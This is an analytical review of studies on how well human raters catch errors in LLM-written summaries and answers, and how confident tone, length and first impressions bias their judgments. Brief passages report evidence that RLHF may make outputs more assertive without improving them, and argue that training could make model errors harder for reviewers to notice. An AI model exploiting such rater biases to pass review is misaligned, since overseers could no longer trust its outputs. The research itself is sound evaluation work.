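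Five language models summarized each book, using a version of the recursive method without the special training. GPT-4 then split each summary into short, self-contained claims, such as "Roman Kitt was engaged to Elinor Little through an arranged marriage by his father." The book's reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, explained the choice, and quoted evidence from the text where possible. Readers could view and search the full text on screen. After marking the claims, they wrote a general comment on each summary, covering omissions, emphasis and the order of events.

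Annotators judged 3,158 claims from a nominal 130 summaries, two of which Claude 3 Opus failed to complete. Each summary took about 1.5 to 2.5 hours to annotate, and a set of five for one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The total cost was $5,200, or $40 per summary, excluding the time annotators had spent reading the books. Each book had about 120 claims, so a reader who already knew the story still needed more than five minutes per claim, including the time to search for evidence and write an explanation.

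| Model | Claims marked faithful | Summaries with every claim faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 0 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 1 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 2 | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 1 | 65% |

The counts of fully faithful summaries come from the paper's appendix, which lists four such summaries. A footnote elsewhere gives a total of five without naming the model that wrote the fifth.

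A strict yes-or-no verdict on each summary would have been nearly useless here, because almost all of them contained at least one claim that a reader did not accept as faithful. It would also have ranked Claude 3 Opus at or near the bottom, even though it had by far the best record on individual claims. People asked for a single verdict may not apply the strict rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that when people label shorter summaries as "faithful", their labels tend to follow the average faithfulness of the sentences, which can hide a local error.

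GPT-3.5 Turbo's two perfect scores are surprising. If each claim independently had a 72% chance of being faithful, a summary with 23 claims would be entirely faithful only about once in 1,900 times. So the errors must cluster, either because some books are easier to summarize or because some readers are more lenient. Almost every book had only one reader, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

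Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type. The largest group (39%) misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% got an event wrong. One summary of *Yellowface*, for example, described a mother confronting the narrator over a stolen manuscript, which never happens in the book. Another 11% were wrong about causes, and 11% were wrong about the book as a whole. About half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute, while the text directly contradicted 37%. A small share (7%) depended on opinion, such as whether a character makes "any real effort" to confront his past.

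It is hard for someone who hasn't read a book to check claims about it. No quotation can prove that a confrontation never takes place, and a claim about a theme may rest on the whole novel. Readers supplied evidence for every part of their reasoning for only about half of the unfaithful claims, and the passages they quoted often gave too little context for an outsider to judge the claim.

Two books had a second reader, so 115 claims received two independent judgments. The readers agreed on 91.3% of them, but because most claims were faithful, chance agreement was about 77% and kappa was only 0.62. This is close to the rough value of 0.6 for Wu and colleagues' whole-book comparisons. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but there is no sign here that judging claim by claim made informed readers agree much more. It did give a location and a reason for each objection, which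 another reader of the book can check.

A list of a summary's claims cannot show what the summary leaves out, so the study relied on readers' general comments to find omissions. According to these comments, between a third and two-thirds of each model's summaries left out key events. The true rates may be higher, since readers did not try to list every omission. Readers also noted that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. To judge balance like this, a reader has to know the whole book and look at the whole summary.

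### Judging coherence without the book

Readers can spot some faults in a summary without having read the book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked four experienced proofreaders to mark every confusing stretch of a summary and write the question it raised. If a summary says that "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a new belief, for example, the reader may ask who the man is. The proofreaders made 1,193 marks on GPT-4 summaries of 100 recent books, with two summaries per book, each generated by a different method. Marking each summary took about 30 minutes and cost $15.

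To check the marks, Chang and colleagues showed them to proofreaders who had not worked on that book's summaries. The proofreaders agreed that the passage was confusing 79.7% of the time. This figure measures how many marks were justified, but not how many problems the first reader missed, because only one person marked each summary. The researchers chose this design partly because earlier studies had found that annotators overlook many errors in machine-written text.

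The method is also limited because readers judge the summary without the book, and better readers would not fix this. The man who seems mysterious in the summary may be mysterious in the novel too, in which case the summary is right. A summary can also be perfectly clear while missing a large part of the story. In a setup that scored among the best for coherence, Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, and left out the first generation entirely. A reader without the book would have no reason to ask about that generation.

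The same four people compared two summaries of each book, one made by merging summaries recursively and the other by updating a running summary as the model read. The recursive summaries were more coherent, with about 89% of sentences free of marked problems, against 82% for the running summaries. The judges preferred the running summaries for level of detail, 83% to 11%, but favored the recursive ones overall, 54% to 44%. With 100 pairs and one judge for each, that overall margin could easily be chance. Some judges said they preferred more detail even at the expense of coherence, though they could not see whether the detail was correct.

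### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Cost still keeps many evaluations small. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) checked its automatic results against human judgments of summaries of a single book, because hiring several people to read more books would have been too expensive.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers who work from memory can check only the surface of a story. This is a reasonable concern about *FABLES*, whose instructions said that readers should not need to reread, although they could search the text. Deng and colleagues gave raters less to read by dividing 16 recent novels into passages of about 4,000 tokens. Models answered questions that each concerned one passage, and raters checked each answer against that passage alone.

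Crowdworkers were inaccurate even when given only short passages. The majority vote of three workers matched the experts' agreed label 67.8% of the time on whether a sentence was faithful, and 86.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a given fact, which requires only comparing two short texts. GPT-4o matched the experts 91.6% and 98.1% of the time on the same tasks. A single passage may also lack the context a rater needs to interpret it, as in the earlier example of the proposal that was really a dance.

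Agreement was much higher in *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of Chinese and English summaries for testing whether models can detect errors. Two annotators checked 204 summaries of texts that ran from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and their agreement on whether a summary contained invented material was 0.902. But they saw each flawed summary next to a sound one and could compare both with the source. Many of the flaws were errors that the researchers had models insert into human-written summaries. The annotators could use differences between the two versions to decide where to look for errors, which someone judging a single summary can't do.

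*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model summaries of five kinds of text, including 300 samples from long Chinese web novels. Three raters saw each source with six summaries in random order, one written by a person and five by models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

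For the novels, agreement between raters was 0.84 on informativeness and between 0.73 and 0.76 on the other three qualities, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scores. Careful selection of raters helped produce these figures. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their scores to follow an expert's, and the researchers later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the other raters'. The exclusions remove careless raters, but they could also remove someone who kept finding errors the others missed.

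Across the five kinds of text, raters ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They scored human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's on coherence. Liu and colleagues warn that an overall preference can reward fluent writing over substance, but their own raters preferred the summaries with better content, even over those from models that wrote more smoothly. The raters had scored informativeness and faithfulness just before ranking the summaries, so they may still have had content in mind.

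## Errors in story summaries that agreeing readers miss

A reader may miss an error in a summary of a novel because the novel is too long to check. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids this problem by using stories that average 767 words. Three language models summarized each of 32 stories from two Reddit forums for amateur fiction, in about a paragraph per story, which gave the StorySumm dataset 96 summaries. The stories and summaries total about 38,000 words, which would take less than three hours to read at 240 words a minute.

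Raters had to say whether a summary misrepresented its story or added details the story didn't support. The instructions told them to ignore general remarks about themes, such as a closing sentence on the power of friendship.

### Who does the rating

In a pilot, four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and four from Upwork gave each summary a single yes-or-no label for faithfulness. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of a group's four workers accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The paper reports that its authors accepted 45% in the same task, but according to its tables, that figure covers only the 33 summaries written by older models. The Upwork figure also matches the result for those 33. The authors accepted 55% of all 96 summaries.

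By the project's final labels, 8 of the 33 summaries were faithful and 25 were flawed. If the Mechanical Turk workers judged the same 33, they rejected only one, so they missed at least 24 of the flawed ones. The Upwork workers found 12 of the 25. Subbiah and colleagues stopped using Mechanical Turk after this and warn others against using it to judge faithfulness.

### Three ways of looking for errors

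The main study compared three procedures on all 96 summaries.

Three Upwork freelancers who passed a short test marked every sentence of each summary as consistent with the story, inconsistent with it, or commentary, and explained each inconsistency. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two freelancers marked the same sentence as inconsistent. Subbiah and colleagues chose this method because LongEval, an earlier study of long summaries, had found that finer-grained judgments raise agreement.

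Three of the paper's authors each gave every summary one overall label, without seeing the others' labels. They then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed.

Three Upwork workers also gave overall labels, but with help from GPT-4, which listed possible errors and gave arguments for and against each. The prompt required GPT-4 to name a possible error even if the summary seemed sound. The workers wrote a short response to each suggestion before judging the summary.

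The final list of unfaithful summaries contains 60 of the 96. It includes every summary that the freelancers or the authors rejected, plus those that the assisted workers rejected for an error the authors confirmed on review.

| Procedure | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Flawed summaries found, of 60 | Sound summaries rejected, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 by definition |
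| Authors, whole summary | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 0 by definition |
| Workers with suggested errors, whole summary | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

These counts come from percentages in the paper's tables, which divide the 60 flawed summaries into 20 "easy" ones, defined as those that all three procedures rejected, and 40 "hard" ones. Of the hard ones, the freelancers found 37.5% (15), the authors 57.5% (23) and the assisted workers 75% (30). The assisted workers rejected 65 summaries, of which 50 were on the final list and 15 were false alarms. The freelancers and authors could not have any false alarms, because every summary they rejected went on the list.

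The freelancers therefore found 58% of the flawed summaries, although the paper's text reports that they found two-thirds of the errors. Without the six flawed summaries that only the assisted workers caught, the share would be 65% (35 of 54), which is closer to the text. By either count, the freelancers' approval was weak evidence that a summary was sound, since 25 of the 61 summaries they accepted were flawed.

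The true detection rate for single errors may be even lower. The tables count summaries, not individual errors, so two procedures can get credit for the same summary even if they flagged different sentences in it.

### How agreement stayed high

Most sentences in these summaries were unproblematic, and raters who agree on those can still miss many of the bad ones. This can happen even at a kappa of 0.85, which is conventionally called almost perfect and which researchers would often accept as a sign that the labels are correct. All three freelancers marked the same sentence in only 14 of the 35 summaries they rejected. In the other 21, one freelancer accepted a sentence that the other two rejected.

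A rough calculation suggests how many errors such raters would miss. Suppose each flawed summary has one error, and each freelancer independently notices it with probability $p$. All three notice it with probability $p^3$, and exactly two do so with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The ratio of 14 to 21 then implies that $p$ is 2/3, so at least two freelancers would notice

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = \frac{8}{27} + \frac{12}{27} \approx 74\%$$

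of the errors. At that rate, finding 35 flawed summaries would mean that about 47 existed. The final list has 60, so the freelancers missed about twice as many as this model predicts (25 instead of 12). The likely reason is that some errors are hard for almost everyone. The authors may also have applied a stricter standard.

The authors found more errors than the freelancers but agreed with each other much less. All three initially gave the same label to only 46% of summaries, whereas three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. Their kappa is not directly comparable with the freelancers', because a whole-summary label changes if a rater notices a problem anywhere in the text. But their disagreement was useful because it led to a discussion in which one author could show the others what they had overlooked. Raters who agree from the start don't have that reason to look again.

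Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that trained annotators checking sentences against long sources were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so about one in nine agreed labels was wrong.

These misses also affect tests of automatic judges. Subbiah and colleagues tested an automatic checker that uses GPT-4 to apply Kim and colleagues' claim-by-claim method. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound summaries accepted and the share of flawed ones caught. Against the freelancers' labels, the checker scored 67% and the authors 69%. Against the final list, the checker scored 65% and the authors 86%. The authors' score rose partly because their own labels helped to make that list, but the freelancers' labels alone would have hidden any difference between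 the checker and the authors.

### An easy error and a hard one

In one story, the narrator trades a gold coin for three silver ones, but the summary says he got 15. All three procedures caught this error, since anyone who looks for the trade in the story will see the correct number.

In another story, a woman with supernatural powers approaches a man, who tells her that he has a husband and is devoted to him. The husband then says, "Get lost, Karen." According to the summary, she "is turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". The freelancers and the authors missed the error, and only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught it.

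The summary's sentence gets the events right but attributes the insult to the wrong man. A reader can confirm that there was a rejection, that the man was gay and that someone called her a Karen, without ever being prompted to check who said it. Once somebody asks, checking the story quickly gives the answer, which is why Subbiah and colleagues describe such errors as obvious only once pointed out. They found that errors that are easy to spot tend to concern the main events of a story, while hard ones often concern small details or slight changes of meaning.

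Marking sentences separately does not solve this problem, because one sentence can contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts on whole summaries tend to follow the average faithfulness of the sentences, and they saw the same pattern within sentences. Some sentences that people had labeled faithful contained unsupported claims. Splitting each sentence into claims might have helped the StorySumm freelancers, but only if one of the claims was about who spoke.

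### What suggested errors do to raters

GPT-4's suggestions helped workers find errors that other people had missed, but also led them to reject 15 of the 36 sound summaries. One story, for example, is about a woman called Hope whose family is under a curse. GPT-4 suggested that calling Hope a victim of the curse was an error, since it was aimed at her father. The workers accepted this, although Hope says in the story that the curse condemned her to the life she leads. GPT-4 had to suggest errors in every summary, so all its suggestions for a sound summary were wrong, and the workers had to reject every one to judge the summary correctly.

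Subbiah and colleagues tried several other kinds of help on the 33 summaries by older models and report the results in the paper's appendix. All the workers in this table came from Upwork.

| Raters and task | Flawed summaries found, of 25 | Sound summaries rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers, one label per summary, no help | 12 | 0 |
| Four workers, after reading a critique by Claude | 9 | 3 |
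| Five workers, after reading one possible error and arguments on both sides | 16 | 3 |
| Three workers, after reading a list of possible errors | 21 | 1 |
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 15 | 0 by definition |
| Three authors, whole summary with discussion | 18 | 0 by definition |

With so few summaries, small differences in the table could be chance, but there is no sign that a general critique helped. The paper's example suggests one reason. Claude correctly identified an error about when a character agrees to go to rehab, but called it minor and concluded that the summary was otherwise consistent. A worker could easily take that as a reason to accept the summary.

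The table also shows that, working from the same summaries, the group that marked every sentence found 15 flawed summaries and the group that gave a single overall label found 12. This is weak evidence that marking every sentence helps modestly, because the groups differed in size and voting rules.

Suggestions are more useful when someone reliable checks the results. The assisted workers rejected 36 summaries that the freelancers had accepted. On review, 21 of these proved flawed, and the authors had already found 15 of the 21 without help.

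Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues used a similar method on an existing collection of document summaries with human labels in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025). A language model proposed as many possible errors as it could, and the researchers decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had called consistent, 128 contained errors, and the total number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. So readers miss errors outside amateur fiction too, even though the summaries printed in the paper are only a sentence long. Two researchers who checked the same 150 examples agreed 88% of the time (kappa 0.73). The team removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, and they acknowledge that their list may still be incomplete.

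The false alarms in StorySumm are a reason to be cautious about studies in which people revise labels after reading a model's arguments. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined news summaries on which two models and the original human labels did not all agree. Two of the researchers settled these cases after reading the models' explanations. They sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported an error in a summary that people had labeled sound, and in 27 of the 40 cases where both models accepted a summary that people had labeled flawed.

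We would expect this if the original annotators had missed many errors, which the other evidence makes likely, but also if people are easily persuaded by a specific objection. Including a few suggestions known to be false would help separate these explanations.

### Errors or interpretations

Some of the freelancers' "misses" may be reasonable readings of a story. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), two of the paper's authors labeled each of StorySumm's 568 summary sentences as objective or subjective. They labeled most of the sentences previously marked unfaithful as subjective. In one example, a story describes a beam of light and "strange figures", and the summary says that aliens abducted the narrator. Many readers find this a fair inference, while others point out that the story never mentions aliens.

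The most common kind of ambiguity was wording that partly matches the story but also allows another reading. The least common was a summary that spelled out something the story's author had deliberately left open. Raters disagreed about as often on summaries by graduate students as on those by models. All three raters gave the same label to 76% of the students' sentences and 73% of the models', a difference that could be chance.

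The 73% is hard to reconcile with the original kappa of 0.85. If every disagreement was two against one, pairs of raters agreed about 82% of the time, and kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so it would be at most about 0.82. The newer figure covers only the 15 stories that had student summaries, and the raters may have been different people, but it suggests that the first study's near-perfect agreement would be hard to reproduce.

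One of the original paper's main examples is open to debate. In the story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine, kills her when she arrives at his home and eats her heart. In Claude 2's summary, he "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The freelancers accepted this, and the paper counts it as an error because the man is luring the woman to her death. But the same summary describes the murder accurately, including that he regards it as an expression of love, so a reader could defend the sentence.

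The mistake about who called the woman a Karen can't be defended that way, and the labels don't show how many of the 25 summaries the freelancers missed contain similar mistakes. The subjective labels can't settle this because the two researchers developed their categories by reading the earlier raters' disagreements and explanations. If raters disagreed about a sentence because one of them was careless, the sentence could look ambiguous.

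An experiment with rewritten sentences suggests that raters disagree partly because of ambiguous wording and partly because of carelessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote sentences to remove ambiguity and errors, and raters judged either the original or the new version. All three raters agreed on 57% of the rewritten sentences, compared with 36% of the originals. At least two of the three judged 89% of the rewritten sentences faithful, compared with 20% of the originals. Clearer wording evidently removed many real objections, but raters still disagreed on over 40% of the rewritten sentences. In a related test with sentences designed to be objective, Subbiah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to mistakes by raters.

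The final list could be too short as well as too strict. The authors found 24 of the 35 summaries that the freelancers had rejected, or 69%. If the 43 flawed summaries they caught were also 69% of the total, there would be about 63, close to the 60 on the list. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Errors that everyone tends to miss would not appear in any of the three sets of labels.

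The sample is also small. With 60 flawed summaries, the freelancers' 58% detection rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because each story had three summaries and only three freelancers marked them. The stories are amateur work and sometimes confusing, though Subbiah and colleagues removed any they found too ambiguous to agree on.

### Whether newer models make subtler errors

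Subbiah and colleagues suggest that errors will become harder to find as models improve. A flawed summary counted as easy if all three freelancers marked the same sentence. Of the flawed summaries, 9 of the 15 by older models were easy, compared with 5 of the 20 by newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

The final labels support this less clearly. By their definition, 10 of the 25 flawed summaries by older models (40%) are easy, compared with 10 of the 35 by newer models (29%). Detection rates hardly changed.

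| Procedure | Flawed summaries found, older models | Flawed summaries found, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 15 of 25 (60%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Authors | 18 of 25 (72%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Workers with suggested errors | 21 of 25 (84%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The newer models wrote fewer flawed summaries than the older ones, 56% against 76%. The number of false alarms changed most. The assisted workers rejected 1 of the 8 sound summaries by older models and 14 of the 28 by newer ones. Eight summaries are too few for a firm comparison, but a method that always proposes errors will tend to produce more false alarms as the share of sound summaries grows.

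Two papers give reasons to expect people to eventually get worse at detecting errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare, so checking highly accurate output could become more difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the errors left after human review will be the kind people miss, and that training could make them even harder to notice. Both are arguments rather than measurements. The newest models in StorySumm date from early 2024, and their summaries still contained errors often enough to give readers good reason to keep looking.

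## Confident tone and length as influences on raters

Readers who miss an error in a story summary often had no reason to stop at the sentence that contains it. Style can affect how often they stop. A model can state the same false claim firmly or tentatively, in a fifty-word paragraph or a 500-word page. If most raters respond to style in the same way, adding more raters will not remove its effect.

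### Which errors lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked two separate groups of crowdworkers to judge the same 900 outputs. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by people or by one of four language models. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes or no for each of ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, factual error, and inconsistency, which meant misrepresenting information in the request (a failure of faithfulness).

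The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the error marks:

$$\text{predicted score} = b - w_1 e_1 - w_2 e_2 - \dots - w_{10} e_{10}$$

Each $e$ is 1 if the output has that type of error and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the predicted score of an output with no errors. A weight $w$ is how many points the predicted score drops when that error is present and the other marks stay the same. For example, if refusals had a weight of 1.0 and factual errors 0.2, a refusal would lower the predicted score by 1 point and a factual error by 0.2 points.

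In the results, refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones, and four types of error had a weight of zero. The zeros are little evidence that those errors didn't affect ratings, because Hosking and colleagues used Lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks every weight and sets the weakest to zero. In its usual form, with the setting they chose, Lasso takes roughly $0.01 / (p(1-p))$ points off the weight of an error that occurs in a share $p$ of outputs. An error in 1% of outputs would have to lower the rating by about a full point to get any weight, and the four types with no weight were the rarest.

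But shrinkage can't explain the low weight on factual errors. Annotators marked factual errors in about 6% of outputs and refusals in about 2%, so shrinkage should have reduced the weight on refusals more.

It is less clear why factual errors lower overall scores so little. A smaller penalty than for refusals could be reasonable, because a factual error may spoil only one sentence while a refusal leaves the user with nothing. The people giving overall scores may also have missed the errors. Finally, annotators agreed less when marking factual errors than when marking refusals (0.64 versus 0.94 on a chance-corrected scale), and noisy marks tend to get smaller weights.

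The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and these followed the error marks more closely for almost every type of error. This is partly because the same person made both judgments. But it also suggests that a checklist changes what people consider when they choose an overall score, either by helping them find errors or by indicating which errors matter.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same task

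Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone affects how crowdworkers mark errors. They instructed five models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs without seeing the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

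| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of outputs to 24%.

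Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers under every instruction, and the gap was largest for assertive text. By the crowdworkers' marks, assertive outputs were the most accurate and cautious ones the least, whereas by the researchers' marks, cautious outputs were the most accurate and assertive ones were less accurate than those with no special instruction. The pattern was similar for inconsistency. Assertive writing even seemed to hide repetition, which crowdworkers marked in 1.2% of assertive outputs and the researchers in 10.5%.

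The researchers divided 300 examples among five instructions, so their figures are imprecise. Their percentages are consistent with 14 factual errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that assertive outputs contained more errors. It gives better evidence that crowdworkers reported about two-thirds fewer errors in assertive text than in cautious text, though nothing suggests that the assertive text contained fewer.

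There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers knew what they were testing and could often have guessed the instruction from the text. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A later experiment changed only the wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of why the behavior in a picture and short description was or wasn't morally acceptable. Most explanations contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged tone (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), a neutral tone, or a confident tone (with words such as "definitely"). Readers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

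Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates appear to include explanations with no planted error, which readers flagged 15.5% of the time. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to object to anything, as well as less likely to notice real errors. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to detect. Readers noticed 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details.

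Tone made almost no difference to how much readers said they trusted the system. Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who noticed the error gave 1.99. Errors evidently do little to reduce trust unless readers notice them, although people who already distrusted the system may have been quicker to report errors.

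It is sensible for raters to consider tone when it carries information about accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Participants gave lower estimates when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". In a simulation, the researchers kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. In those cases, participants' estimates better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the instructions set the tone regardless of how likely the model was to be right, so relying on tone would mislead raters.

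*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested bilingual participants on trivia answers in English and in French, German or Japanese, and reports that people rely too much on overconfident answers across languages.

### Assertive answers and good answers

In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Correlation alone doesn't establish that raters reward a confident tone.

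Raters who like an answer may be more inclined to call it assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and people tend to find good answers persuasive. Other qualities, such as completeness, could also raise both ratings, since a complete answer may be more useful than a vague one and sound more assured.

The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence that a confident tone causes higher ratings. Assertive outputs scored slightly higher than those with no special instruction, and cautious outputs scored lowest. But again the content changed along with the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin, and briefly described how to make ordinary gin. A rater would have good reason to mark this down even if it sounded confident.

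Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, produced more assertive outputs than the other models for a given quality score. Cohere's Command 52B, which had been fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, produced the least assertive outputs for their quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than it increases quality.

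The evidence is weak because the models also differed in size, training data and developer. A fair test would compare versions of one model with and without RLHF. Command 52B had a more modest tone than Llama 2 but a higher average quality score, which does suggest that outputs can be higher in quality without being more assertive.

### First impressions spread to separate ratings

Asking about accuracy separately, so that a pleasing style can't compensate for false claims, may not remove the influence of tone. In the tone experiment, tone affected crowdworkers' answers to a separate question about factual errors, even though they were instructed to check Wikipedia or Google. It also affected readers' answers to a direct question about errors in Park and colleagues' study.

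A test that Hosking and colleagues included to catch inattentive raters helps explain why. In some pairs, one response answered a different prompt. Suppose an accurate recipe for sloe gin appears under a question about repairing a bicycle. A rater who judges each quality independently should mark the recipe as off topic and give it a low overall score, but should not mark it as factually wrong.

Nearly everyone noticed the mismatch, and the misplaced response got the lower rating over 97% of the time. Annotators correctly marked these responses as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and did not mark them down for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

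Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of the whole response and that this opinion then influences their answers to specific questions. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It would also explain the results for tone, because a response that makes a good first impression would seem less likely to contain errors.

However, some annotators may have misunderstood what "factually incorrect" meant. Someone who reads a gin recipe under a question about bicycles might mark it that way because it is the wrong answer. Clearer definitions and examples would fix this, but might do little to stop a general impression that a response is bad from affecting the ratings. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions and trained annotators would only partly solve the problem.

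The two explanations suggest different remedies. If raters misunderstand the categories, developers can rewrite the form. If first impressions affect the ratings, it is more promising to have raters check individual claims against evidence, ideally without seeing the rest of the response. Raters would then be less influenced by an overall impression, though tone could still affect how they read each claim.

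### Why longer answers win

Raters often prefer longer text, for at least three possible reasons. The longer text may contain more of value, such as an extra example or a necessary qualification, in which case the preference is reasonable. The preference is a mistake if the text only looks more thorough, or if it is too long to check and raters therefore find a smaller share of its errors.

In ordinary comparisons, these reasons are hard to separate. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three native speakers judge each pair of answers, which came from 30 models in ten Indian languages. People slightly preferred the longer answer, and the preference grew with the difference in length. For gaps of 40 to 100 words, an automatic judge chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people's preference for length was slightly stronger. Their preference weakened when the gap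 exceeded 100 words. The researchers had limited answers to 300 words, and they suspect that many of the longest contained gibberish.

Watts and colleagues call the preference for longer answers a bias, but their data can't show that it is one. They also observed that people liked answers that explained things with examples. Examples add length, so a longer answer may have won because it was better.

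Ratings of medical answers raise the same difficulty. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (2026), assessors rated answers about when to replace a hip. Each doubling of length was associated with about 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating and about 33 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating. Some of the higher ratings may be deserved, since a longer answer can state more of the medical criteria. The paper warns that its analysis can't show that length caused the higher ratings, and that length may have created a halo effect.

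A clearer test of length adds words without adding content. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) did this in a randomized trial with scientific reviews written by people. The researchers lengthened ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries and headings, copying text from the paper's abstract, and writing out answers that the reviewer had already given in multiple-choice boxes.

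The 458 evaluators were researchers who had reviewed other papers for the conference or supervised their review. Each was randomly assigned to see the original or the lengthened version of one review, along with the paper, and rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7.

The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the lengthened ones 4.29. For randomly chosen evaluators, one of each version, the longer version gets the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if length had no effect. The bias remained even though each version of a review had about 23 evaluators.

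Evaluators also rated four specific qualities on a five-point scale.

| Quality | Increase in average rating for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its judgments | 0.31 |
| Shows an understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The extra text added almost nothing of value, so the result is good evidence that length can raise scores undeservedly. The large increase for coverage suggests that the longer reviews looked more thorough. Evaluators might also have skimmed them and missed their weaknesses, but the rating for well-supported judgments should then have risen more. The smaller increases on other criteria are consistent with a halo effect. For example, ratings of understanding rose even though copying a paper's abstract does not show that the reviewer understood the paper.

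The trial used only ten reviews, so the size of the effect could differ for other texts. Evaluators volunteered, and they might take more care if their ratings had consequences. Experience did not clearly protect against the effect, because the 124 evaluators who had supervised reviewing at the conference also favored the longer versions, by 0.39 points.

Goldberg and colleagues found that a review's verdict influenced raters more than its length did. In a separate analysis, authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.41 points higher when the reviews recommended acceptance than when they recommended rejection, even when the reviews were similar in length and other people had rated them about equally. Authors also rated the favorable reviews about one point higher on each of the four specific qualities, apparently because liking the verdict improved their opinion of the rest of the review.

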